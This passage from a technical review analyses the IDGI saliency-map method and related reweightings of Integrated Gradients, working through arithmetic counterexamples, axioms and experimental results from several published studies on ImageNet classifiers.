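1. Subtract the two outputs to get the change d = F(xⱼ₊₁) − F(xⱼ).
2. Compute the gradient g at xⱼ.
3. Add d × gᵢ² / (g·g) to the attribution of each pixel i, where g·g is the sum of all the squared derivatives.

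The shares gᵢ²/(g·g) are never negative and always add up to 1, so each step adds exactly d to the map. With very small steps, the total for pixel i approaches

IDGIᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ gᵢ²/(g·g) × dF(γ(α))/dα dα

where the last factor is the directional derivative along the path.

For the function x²y on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative with respect to x is always twice the derivative with respect to y. Their squares are in the ratio 4 to 1, so IDGI gives 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y, whereas IG gives 2/3 and 1/3. At (0, 0) both derivatives are zero and the formula divides by zero, so the software has to skip that step or add a small constant.

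IDGI adds little computation to IG, because computing the gradient already requires computing the network's output. Myana and colleagues report that IG and IDGI have the same order of runtime per step.

### Splitting the step

Write s for the step from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁. IG gives pixel i the product gᵢsᵢ. Any step splits into a part along the gradient and a part r at right angles to it:

s = (s·g / g·g) g + r, where r·g = 0

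Multiplying each component by the pixel's derivative splits IG's attribution in the same way:

gᵢsᵢ = gᵢ² (s·g)/(g·g) + gᵢrᵢ

For a short step, s·g is approximately d, the change in output, so the first term is IDGI's attribution. IDGI discards the second term, gᵢrᵢ. The discarded terms sum over all pixels to g·r, which is zero.

In the earlier example, with gradient (3, 4) and step (2, 1), the output changes by 10 and the shares are 9/25 and 16/25, so IDGI gives 3.6 and 6.4. IG gives 6 and 4 because it also includes 2.4 and −2.4 from the part of the step at right angles to the gradient.

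Yang and colleagues describe the same split geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, which they call a hyperplane, although it is flat only for a linear function. The important direction is that of the gradient, and it leads from xⱼ to a projected point on the surface that contains xⱼ₊₁. In the example, the projected point is (1.2, 1.6). The noise direction covers the rest of the step.

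### The argument for discarding the right-angle part

Movement in the noise direction leaves the output unchanged. Since an attribution is supposed to explain the output, Yang and colleagues argue that this movement explains nothing and that the attributions it produces are therefore noise.

Yang and colleagues' theorem supports only the first step of their argument, that the line integral of the gradient from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁ is approximately equal to the one from xⱼ to the projected point. They prove this in a few lines by noting that each integral equals the output at its end minus the output at its start, and that the two integrals start at the same point and end at points with the same output. The proof assumes that the Riemann sum is accurate, which fits their decision to leave numerical error out of their definition of noise.

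The same proof works for every other point on the surface. For 3a + 4b, moving to (3.33, 0) also raises the output from 0 to 10 and gives all 10 units to a, while moving to (0, 2.5) gives all 10 to b. The theorem therefore provides no reason to prefer (1.2, 1.6). That point is the closest to the start, at a distance of 2, but the theorem does not show that the shortest route divides the change correctly between the pixels.

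In the linear example, the noise direction has no total effect only because the 2.4 from a and the −2.4 from b cancel. A saliency map shows each pixel's contribution separately, so it includes both values. Similarly, if a shop sells £240 more of one product and £240 less of another, its total sales stay the same, but a breakdown by product shows both changes.

In a linear model, the amounts IDGI discards are part of the accepted attributions, 6 for a and 4 for b, which equal the drop in output when each pixel alone is set back to zero. IDGI moves 2.4 units from a to b, which reverses the ranking of the two pixels. A linear function has a constant gradient, so saturation, irregular gradients and numerical error cannot explain the difference.

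IDGI also gives the same map to any two inputs with the same output in this model. The input (0, 2.5) also raises the output from 0 to 10, so IDGI again gives 3.6 to a and 6.4 to b, even though a is now zero. IG gives 0 to a and 10 to b. For a linear classifier with a fixed baseline, the pattern of an IDGI map depends only on the classifier's weights, and the image affects only the total that the map divides up.

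One can defend IDGI's attributions as a measure of how sensitive the output is to each pixel, whereas IG measures how much each pixel contributed to the change from the baseline. Myana and colleagues point out that a small random disturbance to one pixel produces variance in the output proportional to the squared derivative. If independent disturbances of equal size affect every pixel, gᵢ²/(g·g) is therefore pixel i's share of the output's variance. In 3a + 4b, a accounts for 36 per cent of the variance and b for 64 per cent.

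### Small cases where the two methods disagree

The following arithmetic examples are invented, not taken from Yang and colleagues. All the functions are linear, so the number of steps makes no difference.

| Function | Movement | IG | IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| a − b | (0, 0) to (2, 1) | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3a + 4b | (0, 0) to (2, 1) | 6 and 4 | 3.6 and 6.4 |
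| The same, with a in units ten times smaller | (0, 0) to (20, 1) | 6 and 4 | 0.06 and 9.94 |

#### A pixel that never moved

In the first case, a stays black and b alone raises the output, yet IDGI gives 80 per cent of the rise to a. Yang and colleagues regard it as an advantage that IDGI can mark unchanged pixels. Their example is a photograph of a black dog that the Xception network correctly classified as a Tibetan terrier. With a black baseline, IG has to give the dog's black pixels zero, whereas IDGI marks them. They argue that a zero should mean that a feature is insignificant, not that the method could give it no other value.

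This complaint about IG is reasonable, but IDGI marks a black pixel because its derivative is large, which does not show that its blackness supports the class. In 2a + b, making pixel a brighter would raise the output, so its blackness keeps the output low. With a white baseline, the path runs from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and IG gives pixel a −2, correctly indicating that turning it black lowered the output by 2. IDGI's +0.8 with the black baseline suggests the opposite.

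Attributing changes in the output to pixels that did not move can help when evidence is redundant. In the earlier function min(1, 1.1x + y) + 0.1c, x and y are object pixels, either of which is enough for the classifier, and c is a background pixel. Guided IG gave 0 to x because the output was already saturated when x moved. Applying IDGI to the same path gives 0.60 to x, 0.50 to y and 0.005 to c. Both object pixels receive credit, which a user would probably want.

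However, c moved first and raised the output by 0.1, and IDGI attributed almost all of that rise to x and y. Combining Guided IG with IDGI will often cause this, because Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives. IDGI then attributes most of the resulting change to the pixels with the largest derivatives, many of which did not move.

#### A pixel that lowers the output

In the function a − b, raising b lowers the output by 1, but IDGI gives b an attribution of +0.5. Squaring removes the sign of each derivative, so all attributions from one step have the sign of d. If the output rises at every step, the map has no negative values. In the retinal scan where IG gave negative values to the interior of each lesion and positive values to its rim, IDGI would make both positive if the output rose steadily.

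Myana and colleagues reply to this objection in an appendix, because their own method, ERIG, also uses squared derivatives. They note that both IDGI and ERIG keep the sign of the output change, so a pixel can have a negative attribution if its share is large on steps where the output falls. They also argue that the sign of a derivative at a single point on the path is unreliable, since irregular gradients can reverse it at the next point.

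To test this, they restored the signs of the derivatives in ERIG. The maps matched the objects better but had lower insertion scores on all six networks. The maps were also less stable, with max sensitivity about 2 to 7 times as high on two transformers and at least ten times as high on the other four networks. Their explanation is that a derivative close to zero can change sign after a tiny change to the image, which makes the attribution jump.

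The reply is convincing for pixels whose derivatives keep changing sign. It doesn't cover a − b, where the derivative with respect to b is −1 everywhere, so its sign never changes. Restoring the signs would not fully solve the problem, because IDGI's attributions would change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0 although the output rises by 1.

#### A change of units

Suppose that a in 3a + 4b is a length in centimetres. Converting it to millimetres changes the input from 2 to 20 and the derivative from 3 to 0.3. IG multiplies the two, so a still receives 6. IDGI uses only the derivative, whose square falls from 9 to 0.09, so a receives 10 × 0.09/16.09, or about 0.06. The amount that IDGI discards as noise rises from 2.4 to 5.94 per feature, although only the unit has changed.

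The property that IDGI lacks here is affine scale invariance. Let T be a transformation that replaces one feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero and d is now a constant. In the notation of *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022), an attribution method A has this property if

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

F∘T⁻¹ is the same model, rewritten to take inputs in the new units. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses temperature to justify the requirement, arguing that an attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit because it should not depend on the units or the position of zero.

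*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves the property for a group of path methods that includes the straight line. Changing a feature's units multiplies its distance by c and divides its derivative by c, so the two factors cancel. IDGI has no distance factor to cancel the change in the derivative. Which directions are at right angles also depends on the units. For example, the surface where 3a + 4b = 10 is a line in the plane of a and b, and stretching the a-axis changes which point on that line is closest to the start.

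*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that, for a specified class of functions, IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry. A monotone path never moves a feature away from its final value. The theorem compares IG with other path methods, so it does not by itself rule out IDGI. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* notes that some broader uniqueness claims of this kind have gaps, because they borrow results that assume non-decreasing functions and non-negative attributions.

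The objection matters less in practice for photographs. Rescaling all intensities from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every derivative by the same factor, which leaves the shares unchanged. Common preprocessing for ImageNet divides the red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, and computing the gradient before or after this division changes the relative weight of any two channels by less than 5 per cent. But the inputs to a medical model, such as age, weight and blood pressure, have no common unit, so the choice of units could determine which feature ranks first.

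#### One large derivative among many small ones

Squaring also favours isolated large derivatives over evidence spread across many pixels. Suppose 10,000 pixels each have a derivative of 1, one more pixel has a derivative of 100, and all of them move by the same distance. The single pixel causes about 1 per cent of the rise in output, and IG attributes that share to it. IDGI attributes half of the rise to it, because its squared derivative of 10,000 equals the sum of the other pixels' squared derivatives.

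This is a problem if large derivatives are irregular. IDGI uses the gradient at each point, unaltered, to separate the important direction from the noise direction, so if the gradient has an erratic spike, the important direction points towards the spike. Myana and colleagues make a similar criticism, that IDGI ties the shares directly to the gradient and has no setting to limit how strongly irregularities affect them.

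### Which axioms IDGI keeps

Yang and colleagues give up linearity and defend IDGI with other axioms used to justify IG. In the linear example, IDGI gives 6 to a for 3a alone and 4 to b for 4b alone. These are the accepted answers, but for the sum 3a + 4b, IDGI gives 3.6 to a and 6.4 to b. A user who averages the outputs of two networks therefore cannot explain the result by averaging their IDGI maps.

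IDGI satisfies completeness as long as no step has a zero gradient, since each step distributes exactly the change in output. It also satisfies sensitivity (b), because a pixel that the function ignores has a zero derivative and so gets a zero share. Implementation invariance holds if the path is itself implementation invariant, as the formula uses only outputs and gradients. Symmetry holds if the path keeps symmetric pixels equal, because their derivatives and shares are then equal too.

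Sensitivity (a) is harder to establish for IDGI. It requires that when the input and baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Path methods meet this requirement because they satisfy completeness and give unchanged features zero attribution. IDGI can give unchanged features non-zero attribution, so completeness does not guarantee sensitivity (a).

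A function with a single ReLU is enough to break the axiom:

F(a, b) = 2a + 2b − ReLU(2a + 3b − 1.5)

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (0, 1), so that only b changes and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. In the first half of the path, where b is below 0.5, the gradient is (2, 2) and the output rises by 1, so IDGI gives 0.5 to each pixel. In the second half, the gradient is (0, −1) and the output falls by 0.5, and IDGI assigns all of this decrease to b. The final attributions are 0.5 for a and 0 for b, so IDGI attributes the entire change in output to a, even though only b changed.

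Such an exact cancellation is unlikely in a photograph, but an axiom has to hold in every case it covers. A claim that IDGI satisfies sensitivity (a) therefore needs an extra condition that excludes functions like this one.

### The Taylor approximation and hidden numerical error

Singhi and Kumari examined the theory of IDGI in their 2024 reproducibility study. They accept the idea of a noise direction and question how the original paper obtains the projected point. Yang and colleagues give the formula

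xⱼ + g × d/(g·g)

without deriving it. Singhi and Kumari show that it comes from a Taylor approximation and not from the theorem. Moving a distance c along the gradient changes the output by approximately c|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. Setting this equal to d gives c ≈ d/|g|, which leads to the formula.

The output at the projected point is therefore only approximately the required value. For f(x) = x² and a step from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3 and the derivative at the start is 2. The formula places the projected point at 2.5, where the output is 6.25 instead of the required 4. For a step from 1 to 1.01, the error in the output is only about 0.0001.

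The straight line along the gradient may also never reach the required output. For min(1, a) + b² at (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), and changing a alone cannot raise the output above 1. If the step leads to (0, 2), where the output is 4, no projected point exists. The IDGI formula still attributes all 4 units to a.

Singhi and Kumari also correct the illustration in the original paper, which shows the output changing linearly with the input along the IG path. That is true only of linear models. Neither this nonlinearity nor the Taylor approximation invalidates the method when the steps are small enough, because the approximation error shrinks as the number of steps grows, as it does in a Riemann sum.

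The more practical problem is that IDGI has no built-in way to detect when the number of steps is too small. The completeness check used for IG doesn't work for IDGI, which measures the change in output first and then divides it among the input features, so the attributions add up to the correct total even if every share is wrong.

The function a + b², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), shows how misleading this can be.

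| Steps | IG: a and b | IG: sum | IDGI: a and b | IDGI: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 and 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.03 and 0.97 | 2 |
| Very many | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.96 and 1.04 | 2 |

The true change in output is 2. With one step, IG's attributions sum to 1, so the error is visible, while IDGI's sum to exactly 2 even though b receives nothing. With ten steps, IDGI still ranks a above b, but with many steps it ranks b above a. Comparing maps made with different numbers of steps, a useful extra check for IG, is therefore essential for IDGI.

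Singhi and Kumari predicted from the Taylor approximation that IDGI would depend more on the number of steps than IG does, and their experiments support this. On Inception V3, going from 8 to 128 steps raised the insertion score by 0.224 for IDGI on the straight path and by only 0.024 for ordinary IG. A comparison that uses few steps may therefore underestimate IDGI. IG's individual attributions may not have converged even though its score changed little, because the insertion score depends only on their ranking.

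The path also affects how many steps contribute much to an IDGI map. Singhi and Kumari examined a Blur IG path and found that most of the sharpening happened in roughly the last 10 per cent of the steps. They suggest that the output stays low and almost constant before then, so the earlier steps add very little to the map. With 128 steps, only about 13 gradients would then determine most of the attributions. They use this to explain why IDGI benefits less from extra steps on the Blur IG path than on the straight line, where the image changes evenly.

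### The strongest case for IDGI

The best reason to use IDGI is its behaviour on saturated segments, which doesn't depend on the claim about right angles. If d is close to zero, every pixel's attribution from that step is close to zero, however large the gradient is. In the earlier example with a gradient of (5, −5) on the flat stretch, IDGI gives each pixel a total of 0.6, while IG gives them 4.1 and −2.9.

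The absolute attributions from one step of IDGI add up to |d|, so a step with a small total cannot contain large positive and negative attributions that cancel, as it can in IG. If the output never falls along the path, the absolute attributions of the whole map add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is the smallest possible value of ℓ, the quantity that Guided IG tries to reduce by changing the path.

Measurements by Miglani and colleagues suggest that this matters for photographs, because the flat part of the path produced a larger IG map than the climb. The flat part accounts for a tenth of the rise in output, so IDGI would give it only a tenth of the total absolute attribution, provided that the output never fell. The drawback is that IDGI relies more on the dark images early in the path, as does dropping the flat part altogether.

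*Integrated Decision Gradients* argues for a similar principle but uses a different formula. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output changes along the path, so points where the output stays constant contribute nothing. However, it keeps IG's distance factor and does not square the derivatives of individual pixels, so a pixel that stays at its baseline value still receives zero.

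IDGI thus limits each step's attribution to the change in output, d, and replaces the pixels' actual movements with the direction of the gradient. Its behaviour on saturated segments supports only the first change, because any rule that divides d using non-negative shares would add equally little there, even one that gives every pixel an equal share.

For instance, one could divide d in proportion to |gᵢsᵢ|, the size of each pixel's contribution under IG. This rule would also give nothing to either pixel on the flat stretch. For 3a + 4b, it would give the accepted 6 and 4, in centimetres or millimetres, and an unmoved pixel would receive zero. It would still lose the negative sign in a − b, giving attributions of 0.67 and 0.33. Comparing this rule with IDGI on the same networks and photographs would show whether using the gradient direction improves the maps, or whether limiting each step's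 total attribution to its change in output is enough.

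## Does IDGI improve saliency maps? The experimental record

Three groups have compared maps made with and without IDGI. Nearly all the scores based on the classifier's response favour IDGI. The localization results conflict, and most of the apparent gain in stability occurs because IDGI maps contain smaller numbers.

### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested eleven ImageNet classifiers from the neural network library TensorFlow. For each network, they used every validation photograph that it labelled correctly, between 33,000 and 39,000 per network. They computed IG, Guided IG and Blur IG maps with 200 steps, then applied IDGI to the same three paths. The table shows some of the results for InceptionV3. Higher values are better in every row.

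| Score | IG | IG + IDGI | Guided IG | Guided IG + IDGI | Blur IG | Blur IG + IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.348 | 0.478 | 0.368 | 0.460 | 0.305 | 0.446 |
| SIC by file size | 0.087 | 0.294 | 0.061 | 0.286 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| SIC by MS-SSIM | 0.211 | 0.287 | 0.215 | 0.285 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.679 | 0.811 | 0.664 | 0.799 | 0.696 | 0.790 |

IDGI improved the result in all 297 comparisons, which covered every combination of nine scores, eleven networks and three paths. This cannot be due to chance, because the smallest gain in insertion was 0.026, and with at least 33,000 photographs the standard error of an insertion score is below 0.003.

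The size of the gain depends heavily on how the score measures the information in an image. On InceptionV3, IDGI raises the SIC score of IG from 0.087 to 0.294 when the measure is file size, but only from 0.211 to 0.287, or 36 per cent, when it is MS-SSIM. The choice of measure mostly affects the score of IG, probably because file size penalises speckled maps. Across the eleven networks, the gain ranges from 2.4-fold to 7.3-fold by file size and from 26 to 62 per cent by MS-SSIM.

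The experiments also show that the benefits of IDGI and a better path are not additive. Without IDGI, Guided IG had a higher insertion score than IG on eight of the eleven networks, but with IDGI, IG's straight path had the highest insertion score and ROC-AUC on all eleven. This fits the mismatch described earlier between the pixels that Guided IG moves and those that IDGI credits.

The tests include only photographs that the model labelled correctly, so they don't measure how well IDGI explains mistakes, which users often want to understand.

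### The reproduction study

Singhi and Kumari set out to check these results. The published code contained the IDGI algorithm but not the full evaluation, so they wrote their own code for the insertion, AIC and SIC scores. They used 128 steps and ten networks from PyTorch, another software library, and left out Xception to save computing time. Each combination of network and method took almost 12 hours on one graphics processor, or about 700 hours for all sixty.

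They did not rerun the localization tests because they were unsure about the object outlines. They had no code for the scores to check and lacked the resources to try every version. The ROC-AUC and F1 gains from 2023 have therefore not yet been directly reproduced.

For the other scores, IDGI improved the result in 165 of 180 comparisons, worsened it in 14 and left it unchanged in one. On the straight path, it raised the average insertion score over the ten networks from 0.113 to 0.298, whereas in the original paper the average rose from 0.308 to 0.428. IDGI's advantage was larger in the reproduction mainly because IG did much worse there. The two groups may have handled signs differently, with one ranking pixels by signed values and the other by absolute values. This choice can matter a great deal for IG, which has many negative attributions, but should matter less for IDGI, which has fewer.

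#### Where IDGI made the scores worse

Twelve of the 14 failures involve Blur IG on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, where IDGI lowered both versions of the insertion score as well as the AIC and SIC scores measured by file size. The insertion losses were small (from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2, for example), while the largest AIC loss was 0.039. The other two failures are the AIC and SIC scores of IG on ResNet152V2, also measured by file size. IDGI did not lower any of the scores measured with MS-SSIM.

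The Blur IG scores behind the twelve failures look inconsistent across similar networks. Blur IG had an insertion score of 0.430 on ResNet101V2 but only 0.140 on ResNet152V2, and 0.256 on VGG19 but only 0.039 on VGG16. In the original paper, the two scores in each pair differ by less than 0.02. Adding IDGI removes most of the gap between the ResNets, giving 0.423 and 0.377. The failures therefore come from unusually high scores for Blur IG, not unusually low ones for IDGI. Either Blur IG suits those three networks exceptionally well or some software setting differed between networks, and it is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

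Singhi and Kumari noticed that all four affected networks have residual (skip) connections and suggested that these might interact with IDGI. They could not demonstrate this and called for further investigation. The existing results give the idea little support. Yang and colleagues tested MobileNetV2 and three ResNets, which also have residual connections, and IDGI improved every score. In the reproduction, IDGI raised the insertion score of Blur IG on ResNet152V2 from 0.140 to 0.377.

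Another possible explanation is that the affected networks were less confident. Both papers report the insertion score with and without dividing by the network's confidence in the full photograph, so the ratio of the two scores gives a rough estimate of that confidence. For IDGI on ResNet50V2, the reproduction reports 0.120 without the division and 0.285 with it, implying an average confidence of about 0.42. The original paper reports 0.431 and 0.450, implying about 0.96. The two groups evidently tested differently trained networks under the same name.

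By this estimate, the four networks with failures had confidences between 0.41 and 0.74, and the other six in the reproduction were at 0.87 or more. All eleven networks in the original paper were above 0.8, and none had a failure. Low confidence therefore fits the results of both studies better than residual connections do, although four networks are too few to establish it as the cause. A direct test would be to train the same residual network twice, once for high confidence and once for low confidence, and apply IDGI to both versions.

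#### Too few steps

The number of steps may also explain some of the failures. Singhi and Kumari repeated their tests of IG and Blur IG with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps on all ten networks. They left out Guided IG because it would have taken too much computation.

On DenseNet169, IDGI raised the insertion score of IG by only 0.008 with 8 steps but by 0.258 with 128. With few steps, IDGI works better on the blurring path than on the straight one. On InceptionV3 with 8 steps, IDGI scored 0.297 on the blurring path and 0.195 on the straight path, but the straight path scored higher from 32 steps on.

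Singhi and Kumari concluded from InceptionV3 that each extra step brings little improvement beyond about 32, but this doesn't hold for the ResNets. On ResNet152V2, the insertion score of IDGI on the straight path rose by 0.040 between 8 and 64 steps and by another 0.048 between 64 and 128, so it was still far from levelling off. The table shows one of the two cases where IDGI made IG worse, AIC by file size on the same network.

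| Steps | IG | IG + IDGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.283 | 0.192 | −0.091 |
| 16 | 0.292 | 0.199 | −0.093 |
| 32 | 0.305 | 0.217 | −0.088 |
| 64 | 0.322 | 0.254 | −0.068 |
| 128 | 0.352 | 0.345 | −0.007 |

If the trend continued, IDGI would overtake IG before the 200 steps that the original paper used. The deficit in SIC also shrank, from 0.097 with 8 steps to 0.020 with 128. For Blur IG on ResNet101V2, the deficit in insertion fell from 0.024 to 0.007. These failures may therefore be due more to the number of steps than to the networks. Rerunning the four affected networks with 200 steps or more would test this.

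### Better rankings but emptier masks

Myana and colleagues compared IG and IDGI on six newer ImageNet networks, using 200 steps and a black baseline. They were introducing a competing method, ERIG, so they had no obvious reason to favor IDGI.

| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, IDGI | Deletion, IG | Deletion, IDGI | IoU, IG | IoU, IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.078 | 0.021 |
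| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.438 | 0.477 | 0.431 | 0.064 | 0.012 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.283 | 0.467 | 0.364 | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.494 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.588 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.734 | 0.679 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

IDGI improved the insertion and deletion scores on all six networks. It also raised AIC on five of them, but on ResNet101 AIC fell from 0.684 to 0.657. The deletion results are especially useful because neither of the earlier studies measured deletion.

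The same pattern appeared on photographs of cats and dogs, where IDGI improved insertion, deletion and AIC on all five networks. The insertion score rose from 0.113 to 0.565 on ResNet-50 but only from 0.843 to 0.859 on ConvNeXt-B.

On IoU, however, IDGI did worse than IG on all eleven networks. On the six ImageNet networks, IG's score was 2.7 to 7.4 times IDGI's. This seems to contradict the original paper, where IDGI improved localization in every case.

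The difference in thresholds described earlier probably explains most of the conflict. Yang and colleagues report F1 at the best threshold for each photograph, which depends only on the order of the pixels by attribution. Myana and colleagues observe that IDGI concentrates much of its attribution in a few isolated, extremely high values, which lowers its score at the fixed thresholds they use.

Squaring the derivatives contributes to these extremes. Within one step, a pixel with a tenth of the largest derivative receives a hundredth of the largest attribution. A pixel reaches the lowest threshold, 0.05, only if its derivative is at least 22 per cent of the largest. Many object pixels can therefore rank above the background and still fall below every threshold, which leaves the masks almost empty.

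Both results can be right, because IDGI may rank the object's pixels well and still leave most of the object nearly black when the map is scaled to its brightest pixel. Capping the values at the 99th percentile before display would make more of the object visible without changing the order of the pixels below the cap. Myana and colleagues do not report ROC-AUC, which could show whether IDGI also ranks object pixels better on the newer networks.

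#### Results on artificial birds

The FunnyBirds images allow a more direct check of whether a map reflects the network. The correctness score compares the map's ranking of the bird's parts with the effect of removing each one. IDGI raised this score on all three networks, from 0.590 to 0.615 on ResNet-50, from 0.670 to 0.688 on VGG16 and from 0.650 to 0.664 on ViT-B. These scores correspond to average rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 for IG and 0.23 to 0.38 for IDGI. The improvement is small, and even the IDGI rankings match the measured effects only loosely.

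IDGI did worse than IG at leaving out parts that the network ignores. The score (higher is better) fell from 0.810 with IG to 0.788 with IDGI on ResNet-50, from 0.970 to 0.949 on VGG16, and from 0.900 to 0.871 on ViT-B. This would be expected if IDGI sometimes credits pixels that had little to do with the change in output, as it does in the small arithmetic examples, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

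Singhi and Kumari compared maps for InceptionV3's two highest-scoring classes by eye. They judged that IDGI highlighted each class slightly better and concluded that it makes a method more class-sensitive. FunnyBirds measures how well attribution moves to the right parts when the class changes. IDGI raised this score slightly on VGG16 and ViT-B but lowered it from 0.980 to 0.958 on ResNet-50, so it has no consistent advantage in class sensitivity.

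### Stability and the size of the numbers

On ResNet101, IDGI is about 1.6 times as stable as IG when measured by relative input stability, which corrects for the size of the maps (18.7 for IDGI and 30.3 for IG; lower is more stable). Max sensitivity lacks this correction and makes IDGI look about 69 times as stable (0.010 for IDGI and 0.687 for IG).

The table gives the same comparison for all six networks, calculated from the scores that Myana and colleagues report. Each number is IG's score divided by IDGI's, so a value above 1 favours IDGI. The scores in the last column come from a search for alterations that change the map but not the predicted class, rather than from random alterations.

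| Network | Max sensitivity | Relative stability, random alterations | Relative stability, harmful alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 69 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MobileNetV4 | 177 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Base | 50 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| EVA-02 | 124 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| DeiT3 | 82 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

After the correction, IDGI keeps a modest advantage over IG against random alterations on most networks and a large one on EVA-02. Its advantage against harmful alterations is small or absent on most networks, and IG is slightly more stable on EfficientNet and ViT-Base. On the cat and dog photographs, IDGI is about 50 to 130 times as stable as IG by max sensitivity, but worse by the relative score on two of five networks.

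Dividing the two ratios for ResNet101 (69 by 1.6) suggests that the values in the IDGI maps are roughly 42 times smaller. Shrinking a map by that factor lowers its noise variance by a factor of about 1,800, but the variance measured with the speckle filter was only about 700 times lower for IDGI. The lower noise score on this network is therefore no evidence that IDGI's map is smoother relative to the size of its values.

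#### The JPEG test

The compression test by Singhi and Kumari raises the same question. They tested whether IDGI reduces numerical problems such as the processor differences in Guided IG maps. They compressed photographs as JPEG files at 75 per cent quality, recomputed the InceptionV3 maps, and took the mean squared difference from the original maps. The table gives the negative logarithm of that difference, so higher values mean more stable maps.

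| Path | Without IDGI | With IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 2.619 | 8.949 |
| Guided IG | 0.845 | 8.029 |
| Blur IG | 3.466 | 8.778 |

Singhi and Kumari do not say whether they first scaled the maps to a common size or which logarithm base they used, and both affect the conclusion. With natural logarithms, the gain for IG means the typical difference between the maps is about 24 times smaller. If the maps were unscaled and their size ratio was close to the 42 estimated for ResNet101, smaller values alone could explain the entire gain. With base 10, the difference is about 1,500 times smaller, too much for size alone to explain.

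The ResNet101 estimate comes from a different network, so it is only a guide. Dividing each difference by the size of the original map would resolve the question. Compression also changes the photograph, not the rounding in the calculation, so the test doesn't directly address the difference between processors that prompted it.

### What the three studies leave untested

None of the three papers reports a test of IDGI on networks with randomised weights. IDGI might do well on such a test because its formula doesn't multiply by the pixel's intensity. But edges in the photograph could still affect the gradients, so it might not pass.

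None of them reports a study with human users either. Such a study could give people either IG or IDGI maps and ask them to predict when a classifier will make a mistake. High insertion scores do not guarantee that people would do better with IDGI, especially if a few very bright pixels dominate the display. The evaluations also leave out medical images. The retinal scans on which SmoothGrad did badly would be a useful test, because IDGI emphasizes a few large derivatives, which could either pick out small lesions or hide the fainter ones.

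The papers also don't compare IDGI with the simpler rule suggested earlier, which divides each change in output in proportion to IG's own contributions. Yang and colleagues attribute IDGI's gains to discarding the noise direction, but without that comparison, the gains could equally come from the limit on each step's total attribution.

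## Reducing noise by reweighting the steps and gradients

IDGI makes two changes to IG at once. It limits how much each step can add to the map, and it changes how the pixels share that amount. Other methods make these changes separately. Some multiply the gradient at each point on the path by a weight v(α), which is the same for every pixel:

Aᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ v(α) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

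IG gives every point on the path a weight of 1. Lowering the weight at some points can suppress a noisy stretch of the path, but it cannot separate a noisy pixel from a useful one at the same point, because both get the same weight. ERIG instead gives each pixel its own share of every change in output.

### Weighting points along the path

The earlier two-pixel example shows the effect of different weights. The gradient is (2, 2) over the first 30 per cent of the path, where the output rises by 1.2, and (5, −5) over the rest, where the output stays constant.

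| Method | Weight v(α) | Pixel a | Pixel b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 4.10 | −2.90 | 1.20 |
| Split IG | 1 until 90% of the rise, then 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | Rate of change of the output | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Path-Sampled IG | α | 2.37 | −2.19 | 0.18 |

Split IG and Integrated Decision Gradients remove the large values of opposite sign from the part of the path where the model's output is flat. Path-Sampled IG keeps more than half of these values and removes almost all of the contribution from the part where the output rises.

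#### Split IG

Miglani and colleagues proposed Split IG along with their measurements of saturation. It keeps only the map from the part of the path before the output has completed 90 per cent of its rise, and discards the flat part that follows.

In the pixel-removal test on Inception-v3, the area between the two output curves was 0.284 for Split IG and 0.249 for IG. The area was also larger for Split IG on ResNet-50 (0.171 against 0.146) and VGG-19 (0.142 against 0.128), so the shorter path ranked pixels better on all three networks. Split IG's maps were also slightly more stable, with the largest relative change across ten random alterations of each photograph falling by 5 to 16 per cent. Smaller attributions cannot explain this improvement, because the change is measured relative to the size of the map.

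Split IG assumes that the output stays high once it has risen. If the output reaches 92 per cent of its final value, drops to 40 per cent and then recovers, the method discards both the drop and the recovery.

#### Integrated Decision Gradients

Integrated Decision Gradients replaces Split IG's sharp cutoff with a continuous weight, the directional derivative dF/dα. *Integrated Decision Gradients* justifies this weight with a new axiom that a point on the path should contribute to the map if and only if the output is changing there. IG and Split IG violate this axiom, but IDGI satisfies it wherever the gradient is defined, because it distributes only the change in output among the pixels.

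The weighting costs the method completeness. Adding up the attributions gives

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα)² dα

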